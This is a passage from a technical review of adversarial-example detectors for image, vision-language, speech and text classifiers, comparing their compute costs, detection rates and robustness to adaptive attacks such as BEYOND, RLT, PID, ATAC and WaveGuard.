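By these figures, BEYOND needs less than 2% of the operations of the 70-layer classifier. He and colleagues conclude that detectors are much lighter than adversarially trained classifiers. They also say BEYOND is faster than Latent Neighborhood Graph because it doesn't compare the image with a stored reference set.

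### One image or 51

The 0.715 GFLOPs almost certainly covers one image, not the 51 that BEYOND processes for each check. On CIFAR-10, the self-supervised model is a ResNet-18. *A Pre-defined Sparse Kernel Based Convolution for Deep CNNs* (2019) lists 0.559 GFLOPs for a ResNet-18 on one CIFAR-10 image, and *A Cross-Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2022) lists 0.59 GFLOPs at the same image size. If 0.715 GFLOPs covered all 51 images, each would need only 0.014 GFLOPs, about a fortieth of the published counts.

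The remaining difference from 0.559 is 0.156 GFLOPs. He et al. say that BEYOND has more parameters and operations than Latent Neighborhood Graph because of its three-layer representation head. The head can explain the extra parameters, since a ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million, which leaves about 9.4 million for the head. But layers of this type use each parameter once per image, so the head adds only about 0.009 GFLOPs. A wider border around the image could account for the rest. If the network's feature maps are 34, 17, 9 and 5 pixels wide instead of 32, 16, 8 and 4, the network and head together need about 0.713 GFLOPs per image.

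The full check then needs 51 × 0.715, or about 36.5 GFLOPs. He et al. do not publish this total, which is an inference from their figure and the published counts for ResNet-18.

The count for the large classifier also covers one image. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, list 38.8 GFLOPs for a network of the same design. That is the whole cost of classifying an image, because an adversarially trained classifier makes no views. BEYOND with 50 views therefore needs 94% as many operations as the 70-layer classifier. Its cost at the other numbers of views that He and colleagues tested would be:

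| Views | Passes through the self-supervised model | GFLOPs | Compared with the 70-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4.3 | 11% |
| 10 | 11 | 7.9 | 20% |
| 25 | 26 | 18.6 | 48% |
| 50 | 51 | 36.5 | 94% |
| 80 | 81 | 57.9 | 149% |

The table of published compute requirements doesn't cover BEYOND's ImageNet model. A ResNet-50 needs about 4 GFLOPs to process one 224 × 224-pixel image, so 51 images would need about 200 GFLOPs.

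An ordinary ResNet-18 classifier with BEYOND needs about 37 GFLOPs, close to the 38.8 of the large classifier without a detector. The better use of that computation depends on the attacker. BEYOND catches most attacks by someone who does not know about it, but its robust accuracy with an ordinary classifier fell to 8–14% under Orthogonal-PGD at 8/255. The 70-layer classifiers, which have no detector to evade, kept 64–66% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

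BEYOND also avoids adversarial training, and the ResNet-18 and the self-supervised model together take up about an eighth of the memory of the large classifier's weights. Adding BEYOND to the large classifier would nearly double the operations, from 38.8 to about 75 GFLOPs.

The operation count for the purification method also seems to leave out most of the computation. *GoogLe2Net* (2023) lists 5.25 GFLOPs for one pass through WRN-28-10, a common CIFAR-10 network, which is the same figure given for Mao and colleagues' method. But *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) reports that their method adjusts each image with up to 40 gradient steps before classifying it and took 407 times as long as the plain model, though it notes that such ratios depend on the architecture, the hardware and the implementation. A gradient step takes roughly as much computation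 as three forward passes, so 40 steps would take at least 630 GFLOPs.

This extra work did not improve robust accuracy for an ordinary classifier under an adaptive attack. He et al. measured 18.97% for Mao et al.'s method and 19.45% for BEYOND.

### What the times include

He and colleagues do not state the hardware, batch size or number of images used for their timings, or whether the times include making the views. Most of each time appears to be fixed overhead, because the 106-layer classifier needs 56% more operations than the 70-layer one but took only 0.03 seconds longer. If the time consists of a fixed part and a part proportional to the operations, the fixed part is about 1.16 of the 70-layer classifier's 1.21 seconds, and might come from loading the model or the data.

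The 1.12 seconds for BEYOND is also very long for one small image. At the speed of the USAD experiments, 51 passes through a CIFAR-10 classifier would take at most about 14 ms, although the hardware may have been different. The published time therefore probably covers many images or includes start-up time, either of which would make it a poor estimate of how long a user would wait for one check.

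For Latent Neighborhood Graph, He and colleagues do not say where the time of 9.22 seconds came from. They say its code is not public, so they copied its detection results from the original paper. If they copied the time too, the two detectors probably ran on different machines.

### The "Overall" figure

Multiplying operations, parameters and seconds gives a number with no practical meaning. Doubling a defence's running time while halving its parameters leaves the product unchanged, even if the longer delay makes the defence unusable. The product also partly counts the same thing twice, because more operations usually take more time. An operator normally has separate limits on delay, memory and running costs, and a low product doesn't guarantee that a defence meets any of them.

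The product also depends heavily on what each column includes. Using 36.5 GFLOPs instead of 0.715 raises BEYOND's score from 16.5 to about 842. This moves it from slightly below Latent Neighborhood Graph's score to far above it, although that method's count may also omit work, such as searching the reference set. BEYOND's score would still be about a fourteenth of the large classifier's, mainly because the self-supervised model has far fewer parameters.

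The table also has smaller errors. The values listed for Latent Neighborhood Graph multiply to 21.97, not the printed 20.521. The printed product matches the 2022 version of the table, in which He and colleagues gave the method 7.95 million parameters and BEYOND 19.67 million. Both counts rose by almost 5% in the 2024 version, which is the difference between counting in units of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) and in millions. The large classifier's count stayed at 254.44, but Huang and colleagues list 267 million for the same design, about 5% more. The 2024 table therefore appears to mix the two units.

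### What a cost report should contain

Five measurements would let an operator compare detectors:

- **Forward passes per input**, for each model, with gradient steps listed separately. This figure doesn't depend on the hardware.
- **Delay at batch size one**, from receiving an input to deciding whether to flag it, including the time to make the views.
- **Throughput**, the number of inputs per second when the hardware is fully loaded.
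- **Peak memory**, including layer outputs as well as weights.
- **TPR at a low FPR**, measured with the same number of views as the costs.

The delay and throughput should come with the name of the hardware and the same measurements for the classifier alone. The two evaluations with the most detailed costs cover only part of this list:

| | Kalita and Singh | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 7 | 51, plus one by the classifier |
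| Delay at batch size one | not reported | 1.12 s, batch size not stated |
| Throughput | not reported | not reported |
| Memory | no second model, peak not reported | 20.62 million parameters, peak not reported |
| TPR at a fixed FPR | not reported | at 5% and 3% |
| Hardware | RTX 4050 laptop GPU | not stated |

A ratio such as Kalita and Singh's slowdown of 7.9 to 15.2 times doesn't by itself show whether a detector is fast enough. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) make this argument about test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to changing inputs while in use. They recommend measuring running time in milliseconds against a real deadline, such as the interval between a camera's frames. In 240 tests with time limits, the method that was most often the best without a limit was beaten 211 times.

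The same reversal could happen with detectors. Suppose an image arrives every 50 ms, and a detector with a TPR of 90% takes 120 ms to check one. If it checks images one at a time and the system accepts those it has no time to check, it examines about 42% of the images and catches 37.5% of the attacks. A detector with a TPR of 60% that takes 40 ms could check every image and would catch 60% of the attacks.

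## Ways to detect with fewer views

A detector can use fewer views if each one is more informative, if a second model replaces the omitted views, or if it stops adding views once the answer is clear. Skipping the check whenever the classifier is confident would also reduce the number of views, but it would let most strong attacks through.

### Learned transformations and layer recovery

Most detectors use ready-made transformations such as flips and crops. Yun and colleagues fit their transformations to the classifier, using only clean images. Their detector, Recovery and Logit Testing (RLT), adds a score computed from transformed copies to one computed without them.

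The logit-layer score measures how much the prediction changes on a view compared with how much the network's internal features change. With K views, it is

LT = (1/K) Σ [log(H × P_k + c) − log(F_k + c)],

where the sum runs over the views and

- P_k is the change in the prediction: the squared distance between the class probabilities for view k and a list with 1 for the original label and 0 for every other class
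- F_k is the change in the features, averaged over several layers
- H is the entropy of the class probabilities for the original, which is low when the classifier is confident
- c is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero.

The classifier calls the earlier picture of a cat a dog, with probabilities of 0.05 for cat, 0.92 for dog and 0.03 for frog, so the entropy H is 0.33. If a view gives 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, then P is 0.45² + 0.40² + 0.05² = 0.365. With a feature change of 0.5, the score is log(0.33 × 0.365/0.5) = −1.4. A clean picture of a dog with the same original probabilities and feature change, whose view gives 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04, scores −4.6.

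Each transformation initially leaves the image unchanged. Training then adjusts it to minimize LT on clean images, so it learns to change the features a lot without changing the prediction. If it changes the prediction on a new image, that image may be adversarial.

The layer-recovery score, RT, uses only the original image. It is based on the idea that an attack's effect grows suddenly at a few layers of the network. Yun and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of classifier and image set. In 87.5% of attacked images, the effect grew faster at one or more layers than their limit for ordinary changes, compared with 3.6% of images with a crop, a flip or random noise.

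To turn this idea into a score for a single image, they train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. If e is the list of reconstruction errors for n layers, the score is

RT = [log n − entropy(softmax(e))] × log(average of e).

The first factor is zero when all the errors are equal and approaches log n when one layer's error is much larger than the rest. The second factor depends on the overall size of the errors.

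RLT rescales both scores so that clean images follow a standard normal distribution, then adds their squares. Squaring makes an unusually low score as suspicious as an unusually high one. This probably explains how LT detects PGD, which makes the classifier so confident that H falls close to zero and LT falls far below its normal range. Removing H from the formula cut LT's AUC against PGD from 98.61% to 59.37%. In a separate analysis, almost no PGD images had an LT above the limit for ordinary transformed images. The score may therefore detect PGD mostly through excessive confidence rather than disagreement between copies, and an attacker could avoid excessive confidence by stopping the attack earlier.

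### Results and cost of RLT

Yun and colleagues varied the number of learned transformations from one to four on CIFAR-10. LT's average AUC over five attacks changed by at most 0.13 percentage points, so one transformation did about as well as four. This may be because much of the signal comes from H, which depends only on the original image.

On CIFAR-10, RLT had a higher AUC than BEYOND's published figures for FGSM (99.85% versus 98.89%) and AutoAttack (99.99% versus 99.16%), but a lower one for Square (95.95% versus 99.27%). On ImageNet, RLT did better than BEYOND against PGD (99.99% versus 96.26%) but worse against C&W (91.19% versus 95.46%).

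The AutoAttack result looks weaker at a fixed false positive rate (FPR). RLT flagged 88.86% of AutoAttack images at an FPR of 5%, and only 93.87% at an FPR of 50%. With those rates, the AUC can't be higher than about 96%, so the figure of 99.99% must come from a different test or selection of images. The detection rates may be lower because they count unchanged images as attacks. AutoAttack normally doesn't change an image that the classifier already gets wrong, and this classifier got 7.5% of the clean images wrong.

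RLT needs much less computation and fewer parameters than BEYOND. Yun and colleagues report 0.491 GFLOPs and 2.59 million extra parameters for RLT, about one and a half times as many parameters as the classifier has. BEYOND has 20.62 million parameters and needs about 36.5 GFLOPs to process an image and its 50 views. The classifier, a ResNet-110, needs about 0.25 GFLOPs for a CIFAR-10 image, so RLT's 0.491 GFLOPs is enough for about two passes, one on the original and one on a single view. Processing the original and four views would take five passes, or about 1.25 GFLOPs.

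The recovery networks can be smaller still. For a ResNet-110 classifier on CIFAR-100, recovery networks with about a quarter as many parameters as the classifier detected PGD attacks with an AUC of 99.57%, compared with 99.84% for the largest recovery networks. Shrinking them is harder when the classifier is already small. With MobileNet, reducing them from 1.89 to 0.07 times the classifier's size lowered the AUC from 97.37% to 87.66%.

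These savings require more setup. In one test, Yun and colleagues used 40,000 clean images to train the transformations and recovery networks, 5,000 to put the scores on a common scale and another 5,000 to set the threshold. The operator has to repeat the training for each new classifier, whereas BEYOND can keep the same self-supervised model.

### RLT under adaptive attacks

The robust accuracies under Orthogonal-PGD, which targets the classifier and the detector in turn, were:

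| Detector | 0.01, 5% FPR | 0.01, 50% FPR | 8/255, 5% FPR | 8/255, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 75.40% | 99.58% | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| BEYOND | 88.38% | 98.81% | 13.80% | 48.20% |

BEYOND did better at the small budget and a 5% FPR, and RLT did better in the other three cases. The BEYOND figures are those He and colleagues published for the orthogonal variant, not an independent rerun. If He and colleagues used their usual ResNet-18 for this test, the two detectors were also protecting different kinds of classifier.

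Using RLT's two scores together makes the detector somewhat harder to attack. When the detector used only one score and the attacker targeted it, robust accuracy at 8/255 and an FPR of 5% was about 17%, half of what it was with both scores.

A stronger, more direct attack used PGD to raise the classifier's loss and lower the RLT score at the same time, with a weight of λ on the RLT score. At 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, robust accuracy was 23.39% with λ at 0.25, 22.64% at 0.5 and 20.72% at 1. Accuracy was still falling at the largest weight tested, so a larger one might have lowered it further. At λ = 1, the standard deviation across the five runs was 8 percentage points. An attacker can run the attack several times and keep any image that succeeds.

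The attack's gradients suggest that layer recovery is the harder part to evade. On successful PGD images, the direction that lowered RT nearly always opposed the one that fooled the classifier, with a median cosine similarity of −0.76. For LT, the score that uses views, the median was 0.09, so an attacker could often lower it without losing much progress against the classifier. As with BEYOND's two tests, though, a perturbation may still achieve both aims when the gradients are opposed.

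RLT also helped one classifier that was already adversarially trained. Under an adaptive attack, RLT raised the classifier's robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08%, which means it caught about 62% of the attacks that fooled the classifier.

### One random perturbation and the direction of an attack

In 2020, Wu and colleagues tried to get more information from a single random perturbation. Their detector starts a new attack on the image and measures the direction in which the features move. For a clean image, this direction should hardly change with a little random noise, and it should be much the same for a similar clean image. It should be less consistent if someone has already attacked the image.

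The detector works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image to make one view.
2. Find the stored clean image that is closest to the input among those of the predicted class.
3. For each of the classifier's four most probable classes, take one small FGSM step from the input, from the view and from the stored image.
4. Record how each step changes the features, and measure the angles between the three directions.
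5. Give these angles to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which decides whether the input is adversarial. It learns this from examples of attacks.

The average AUC over five attacks was 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on ImageNet. Using five random perturbations instead of one raised the AUC against FGSM by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Reducing the number of classes from four to one had a larger effect, lowering the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 99.8% to 94.1%.

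The detector makes only one view, but it needs far more computation than "one perturbation" suggests. Taking four steps from each of three images requires 12 gradients, and the network has to process the result of every step. If computing a gradient takes about as long as two forward passes on top of the initial one, the whole check takes the equivalent of about 39 forward passes. Storing the results for the clean images in advance would reduce this to about 26. Both totals are below BEYOND's 51 passes.

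It also gave little protection against an attacker who knew about it. On 1,000 ImageNet images with a large budget of 0.1, an adaptive attack reduced the AUC to between 62.5% and 64.1%. Comparing the image with one noisy copy scored about 53% under the same kind of attack.

### A second model instead of views

BEYOND uses both a second model and 50 views. In *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that uses a different second model and no transformed views. Their Prediction Inconsistency Detector (PID) runs the unmodified image through the classifier and the second model. The score is one minus the probability that the second model gives to the classifier's label. For example, if the classifier labels the image "dog" and the second model gives dog a probability of 0.03, the score is 0.97.

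The table gives AUCs. The two middle columns are averages over ten attack settings, none of which took account of the detector, while the last column is for an adaptive attack at 8/255:

| Images | Classifier | Feature squeezing | PID | PID, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 82.36% | 99.29% | 58.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarially trained | 63.80% | 99.30% | 87.19% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 76.14% | 98.31% | 79.28% |
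| ImageNet | adversarially trained | 67.34% | 96.81% | 86.00% |

So two models can detect ordinary attacks very well without any views, provided an attack on one does not also fool the other. The classifiers here were convolutional networks, and the second model was ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer. When Han and colleagues tried an ordinary convolutional network as the second model on CIFAR-10, it often gave high probabilities to the same wrong labels. BEYOND's self-supervised model for CIFAR-10 is also a convolutional network, so BEYOND may depend more on its views than PID's results suggest.

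Using only the classifier's label, and not its confidence, was also important. Adversarially trained classifiers are less confident on all inputs, so their probabilities differ from the second model's even on clean images. When Han and colleagues compared the full lists of probabilities instead, the average AUC with the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 99.30% to 78.94%.

The adaptive attack pushed both models toward the same wrong label, weighting them equally. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it reduced PID's detection to only slightly better than chance. Han and colleagues tried only this weighting, so a better-tuned attack might reduce detection further.

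PID needs one extra forward pass, through ViT-L/16, which has about 300 million parameters and takes about 60 GFLOPs to process a 224 × 224-pixel image. On ImageNet, that is less than a third of the roughly 200 GFLOPs that BEYOND needs. On CIFAR-10, if the system enlarges the images to 224 × 224 pixels, as ViT-L/16 normally requires, that one pass takes more computation than all 51 of BEYOND's passes through its much smaller model.

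The second model was also more accurate than the classifier it protected: it classified 98.35% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with the classifier's 92.21%. An operator who can run the second model on every input might do better using its answers directly. PID makes more sense when the operator can't replace the classifier, or when a smaller second model is good enough.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

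A detector with a fixed number of views makes all of them, even when the first few are enough to tell whether the input is adversarial. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, instead checks after each observation whether there is enough evidence to stop.

In the earlier example, a view disagrees with the original label with probability 0.05 on a clean image and 0.40 on an attacked one. If false alarms and missed attacks may each occur at most 5% of the time, a detector that uses a fixed number of views needs 14, and it flags the image if at least three disagree.

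The sequential test keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each view adds the logarithm of how much more likely its result is on an attacked image than on a clean one:

- a disagreement adds ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08
- an agreement adds ln(0.60/0.95) = −0.46.

The detector flags the image when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and accepts it when the total falls to −2.94. If the first four views agree, disagree, agree and disagree, the total is −0.46, 1.62, 1.16 and then 3.24, so the detector flags the image after the fourth view. If the first seven views all agree, the total falls to −3.22 and the detector accepts the image.

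Wald's formula for the average number of views divides the average final total by the average change per view. On a clean image, the total changes by an average of 0.05 × 2.08 − 0.95 × 0.46 = −0.333 per view. It ends near −2.94 in 95% of cases and near 2.94 in the other 5%, for an average of −2.65. The test therefore takes about 2.65/0.333 = 8 views. On an attacked image, the average change is 0.40 × 2.08 − 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.556, and the test takes about 2.65/0.556 = 5 views.

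These figures are slightly too low because the total usually passes the limit instead of landing exactly on it. Adding up the probabilities of all the possible sequences gives the exact values:

| | Fixed test | Sequential test, Wald's formula | Sequential test, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average views, clean image | 14 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Average views, attacked image | 14 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Clean images flagged | 3.0% | 5% | 2.4% |
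| Attacked images missed | 4.0% | 5% | 4.2% |

At similar error rates, the sequential test uses about 36% fewer views on clean images, which make up nearly all traffic when attacks are rare.

The sequential test saves more views when the operator wants very few false alarms. For an FPR of 0.01% and a miss rate of 5%, a fixed test needs 30 views. In the sequential test, the lower FPR raises the limit for flagging an image from 2.94 to 9.16 but hardly changes the limit for accepting one, so a clean image still takes only about 10 views on average. Most of the extra views go to attacked images, which take 15 or more.

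All these figures assume independent views. In the earlier example where 6% of clean images disagree in half their views, the test would flag almost all of those images, and the FPR would be about 6% instead of 2.4%. An operator should therefore set the limits by trying them on clean images rather than relying on Wald's formula. Using different kinds of transformation for the early views should also help.

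If the order of views were fixed, an attacker could focus on keeping the prediction stable on the first seven. Choosing the order at random for each input would make this harder, although a perturbation that survives every kind of transformation would still evade detection.

Stopping early can also increase the delay for a single user, because the detector must wait for each result before deciding whether to continue. On the imaginary GPU from the cost example, which takes 4 ms for any batch of up to 32 small images, the fixed test could process the original and all 14 views in 4 ms. The sequential test would take about 40 ms on average if it ran one image at a time. Running the original and the first seven views as one batch avoids most of this delay, since about 70% of clean images would pass after that batch. A busy service can also fill its batches with views of other users' images.

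Model mutation testing, a detector that Jingyi Wang and colleagues published in 2019, uses Wald's test in a similar way. It makes small random changes to copies of the classifier instead of to the image, and stops testing copies once the share that give the image a different label is clearly high or clearly low.

### Why confident inputs need checking too

Checking only the images with uncertain predictions could save a lot of computation, since most clean images get confident predictions, but it could miss attacks, which often produce even higher confidence. In Kalita and Singh's PGD test at 8/255, on average, only 2.3% of clean images got a more confident prediction than an attacked image did.

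Skipping the check for any input more confident than the median clean image would save half of the extra computation but miss at least 95% of the attacks. On average, only 2.3% of clean images are more confident than an attacked image, so at most 4.6% of attacked images can be at or below the clean median and get checked. Even if the system skipped only inputs as confident as the top fifth of clean images, it would miss at least 88% of the attacks. Skipping half of the inputs at random would save as much computation as the median rule and miss only half of the attacks that the detector could have caught.

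The no-flip certificate has the same weakness, since an attacker can produce the large margins that it relies on. A large margin proves that an input is safe only if there is a reliable limit on how quickly the logits can change. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, derived such a condition. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the classifier, which means that moving the input by a Euclidean distance d changes the logits by at most Ld. Suppose that an attack with a Euclidean budget of ε changes the label from cat to dog:

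1. On the clean image, cat leads dog by at least the clean margin.
2. On the attacked image, dog leads cat by at least the attacked margin.
3. The gap between the two logits has therefore changed by at least the sum of the two margins.
4. The logits as a whole can change by at most Lε, so the gap between any two of them can change by at most √2Lε.

The attacked margin is therefore at most √2Lε minus the clean margin. If L is 1 and ε is 0.5, no successful attack within the budget can have a margin above 0.71, so the system could safely skip checking any input with a larger margin.

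Some specially built networks have a small known value of L, but they tend to be less accurate on clean images. For ordinary networks, the upper limits on L that researchers can calculate are far too large to be useful. If the best available limit were 1,000, an input would need a margin above 707 to be safe.

Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L separately for each input. Their detector perturbs the image with several gradient steps meant to change its label and measures how quickly the margin shrinks. It then flags the image if the margins are too small for the estimated L and the chosen budget. With a VGG16 classifier on CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every attack they tested within the budget. But the estimate was high enough to prove this for only 62–82% of the attacks, so a large margin by this measure doesn't guarantee that an input is safe.

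The method can also reject many clean images. At a Euclidean budget of 0.5, one version flagged 93.6% of them, and adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%. On CIFAR-10, an attack limited to 8/255 per pixel value can reach a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times that budget. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, the detector caught all the tested attacks and flagged 3.6% of clean images, but the budget was only 0.1.

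## The same test for audio, text and vision-language models

The four-step detector requires a change that should preserve the right answer and a way to measure how much two outputs differ, so it isn't limited to pictures or class labels. Both are easy to find for photographs but harder to find for sentences, where changing one word can alter the meaning, and for chatbots, which may give two different answers to the same question.

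### CLIP and aligned shifts

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar representations. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, make five views of each picture: a horizontal flip and rotations of 15° and 30° in both directions. Their test works as follows:

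1. For each view, compute the drift, which is the difference between its representation and that of the original.
2. Average the five drifts.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each drift and the average drift, and call the mean of these values τ.
4. Treat the picture as attacked if τ is above 0.85.

Here, drifts that point the same way suggest an attack. On a clean picture, a flip and a rotation each shift the representation a little, but in different directions. An attack has already pushed the original's representation a long way in one direction, and each view undoes part of that push, so all five drifts line up. Similarly, in the test of Roth and colleagues, noise shifts the logits of an attacked image towards the true class.

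If the drifts have equal length and every pair has cosine similarity c, then with K views

τ = √[(1 + (K − 1)c)/K].

Five drifts at right angles to one another give a τ of 0.45 rather than zero, because each drift is part of the average. For τ to reach 0.85, c has to be about 0.65. With one view, τ is always 1, so the test can't work.

The score separated clean from attacked pictures with an AUC of nearly 100% on every set of images Su and Balogh checked. They also use it to correct labels, by moving a flagged picture's representation along the average drift before CLIP classifies the picture. Their formula has the wrong sign for this, so it moves the representation away from the views. The sign error doesn't affect τ, because reversing every drift leaves the angles between them unchanged.

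Against PGD at 4/255, the corrected labels were right for 80.9% of attacked pictures on average over 13 sets of images, compared with 0.1% for CLIP alone. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 62.6% to 60.2%. It is odd for a model to do better on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Su and Balogh suspected that the attack gives the answer away: PGD uses the true label to decide which way to push, so the opposite direction points back to that label. They tested this on six of the sets with attacks that reveal less:

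| Attack at 4/255 | Corrected labels that were right |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 81.4% |
| PGD that stops once the label changes | 54.1% |
| PGD that moves the representation without using any label | 37.5% |
| PGD aimed at a chosen wrong label | 35.4% |

Adaptive attacks did more damage. They were tested on six sets, only two of which were also in the previous test. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 24.3% when the attack kept the drifts scattered, and to 7.2% when it aligned them so that the correction led to a wrong label. The second attack works only because the system corrects the pictures it flags. A system that rejected flagged pictures instead would stop many of these attacks, because the attacks raise τ.

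Using ten views instead of five lowered accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 66.4% on five sets of images. Part of the loss may come from the threshold, which Su and Balogh appear to have left at 0.85. By the formula above, ten drifts need a pairwise similarity of 0.69 to reach that threshold, so the test became stricter. The kind of view mattered much more than the number. With five colour changes, accuracy under attack was only 2.7%, although colour jitter was among the best transformations in He and colleagues' ranking for BEYOND. CLIP's representations are sensitive to colour changes even on clean pictures, which probably hides the effect of the attack.

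The six encoder passes took 18.4 seconds per 1,000 pictures on one GPU, about five times as long as CLIP alone.

### Response profiles

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares a picture with 70 general phrases about subjects such as animals, vehicles, food and scenes, then reduces the 70 similarities to 43 numbers. Most of these describe the original picture alone, such as how strongly it matches each category and how far the matches differ from those of clean pictures. Two depend on three extra views of the picture: one slightly shifted, one slightly blurred and one with slightly different contrast. These two numbers are the average similarity between the original's representation and those of the views, and the average change in the 70 similarities. A small network trained on clean and attacked pictures uses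 the 43 numbers to decide whether the picture is adversarial.

With a separate detector trained for each attack, the AUC was between 91.0% and 99.95% across three image datasets, three versions of CLIP and five attacks. Detectors trained only on PGD had an AUC of at least 90.1% on the other four attacks. Softmax confidence alone was much worse than the full detector on STL-10, but on Tiny ImageNet with one version of CLIP it was better on four of the five attacks.

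Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured the delay for one picture at a time on an A100 GPU. They give no accuracy for the one-pass version they timed. The closest result comes from a test on CIFAR-10 with PGD in which they left out the two view-based measures and the length of the representation:

| Version | Encoder passes | Delay, CIFAR-10 | Delay, STL-10 | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
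| Softmax confidence | 1 | 5.9 ms | 5.8 ms | 89.95% | not reported |
| Without extra views | 1 | 12.8 ms | 12.9 ms | 97.18% | 86.55% |
| With three extra views | 4 | 29.3 ms | 30.1 ms | 98.70% | 92.85% |

The extra views cut the share of missed attacks from 13.5% to 7.2% but made each check take about 2.3 times as long. Each view added about 5.5 ms, nearly as long as an ordinary classification takes, which suggests that the detector processed the views one after another. Batching them could remove much of that delay.

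When the attacks also targeted the detector, its average AUC fell to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. The best of four detectors based on distances between representations scored 69.3% and 75.2% under the same procedure. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say little about how they combined the attack's two objectives, so it is hard to judge how close these figures are to the worst case.

### Speech recognition

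An attack on a speech recogniser adds faint noise to a recording so that the recogniser mistranscribes it, often as a command the attacker chose. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) makes one transformed copy of the recording, transcribes both versions and compares the transcripts, so each check takes two passes through the recogniser.

The output is a sentence, so the consistency score is the character error rate, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. For example, "call me back" and "call me black" differ by one edit in 13 characters, or 7.7%. The command an attacker chooses usually has little in common with the original sentence. In one example, the recogniser transcribed the audio as a command to open a website, but after a transformation it transcribed almost exactly what the speaker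 had said: "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about".

The transformations must leave the words intelligible. Three of them resemble feature squeezing, applied to sound. One rounds the signal to 6 bits, one discards samples and fills them in again, and one turns down very high and very low frequencies. The other two rebuild the recording from a compact description of speech. The Mel method keeps the loudness of frequency bands spaced roughly as people hear them, and linear predictive coding (LPC) keeps the settings of a simple model of the vocal tract.

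Hussain and colleagues tested these on 100 recordings. The table gives detection accuracy against an attack that forces the model to output a chosen phrase and against a universal attack, which adds the same noise to every recording. The last two columns are for an adaptive attack that tries to get the chosen phrase from both versions of the recording.

| Transformation | Chosen phrase | Universal noise | AUC, adaptive attack | Peak noise, adaptive attack (maximum 32,768) |
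|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding samples | 100% | 88% | 31% | 342 |
| Rounding | 98.5% | 88% | 11% | 215 |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 86% | 45% | 92 |
| Mel | 100% | 92% | 97% | 500 |
| LPC | 100% | 83% | 94% | 500 |

Universal noise is harder to detect because it garbles the sentence instead of replacing it, so the two transcriptions have more in common.

Under the adaptive attack, the first three transformations did worse than chance. Mel and LPC failed only when the peak noise rose above 2,000, which made the noise 15 to 17 decibels quieter than the speech. The background noise of a quiet room is about 31 decibels quieter than a person talking, so a listener would clearly hear the attack. Hussain and colleagues argue that speech is harder to attack than images because the perturbation has to produce the attacker's chosen text at every moment of both recordings, not just one wrong label. Their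 attack gave the two recordings fixed, equal weights, though, and a better-designed attack might need less noise.

The method also looks less secure against newer attacks. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that alters speech features and then rebuilds the sound from them. Even after WaveGuard processed the attacked audio, the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had a word error rate of 54.75%. That test used WaveGuard to clean the audio rather than to detect adversarial examples.

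*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) runs the same recogniser on an unchanged recording in one 32-bit and two 16-bit number formats, and flags the recording if the three transcriptions differ by an unusual amount. An attack computed for one format often fails in another, while the transcription of clean speech usually stays nearly the same. For one recogniser, however, changing the format raised the share of clean sentences with at least one error from 32% to 59%, so at least 27% of its transcriptions must have changed. An operator would need a high threshold for that recogniser and would miss more attacks.

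An attacker can also optimise the noise for all three formats at once. Pizarro and colleagues therefore combine their score with a measure of the recogniser's uncertainty. They report that adaptive attackers then had to add clearly audible noise.

### Text classification

Many attacks on text classifiers replace words with synonyms until the label changes. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) also use synonym replacement to detect these attacks. They make 25 copies of the text and replace 60% or 80% of the words in each with random synonyms, leaving very common words alone. They then add up the logits for all the copies and flag the text if the label with the highest total differs from the classifier's label for the original.

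This works because the words an attack replaces depend on one another. When Wang and colleagues hid 40% of the words at random, a news classifier still labeled over 90% of clean texts correctly and recovered the correct label for about half of the attacked texts. Replacing words with synonyms changes the meaning less than hiding them does.

Random synonyms can still be poor, but one bad copy has little effect on a sum of 25 predictions. An attacked news story about a web browser flaw had fooled the classifier into labelling it world news. In one copy, "puts users at risk" became "blue users at risk", but the combined vote still chose science and technology, with 93.6% confidence.

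Across three sets of texts and three classifiers, the F1 score averaged over five attacks ranged from 89.8% to 96.5%. Performance rose with the number of copies up to about ten and then stayed steady, so 25 copies may be more than necessary. The method has no adjustable threshold, so it is simple to set up, but the operator can't directly choose the FPR.

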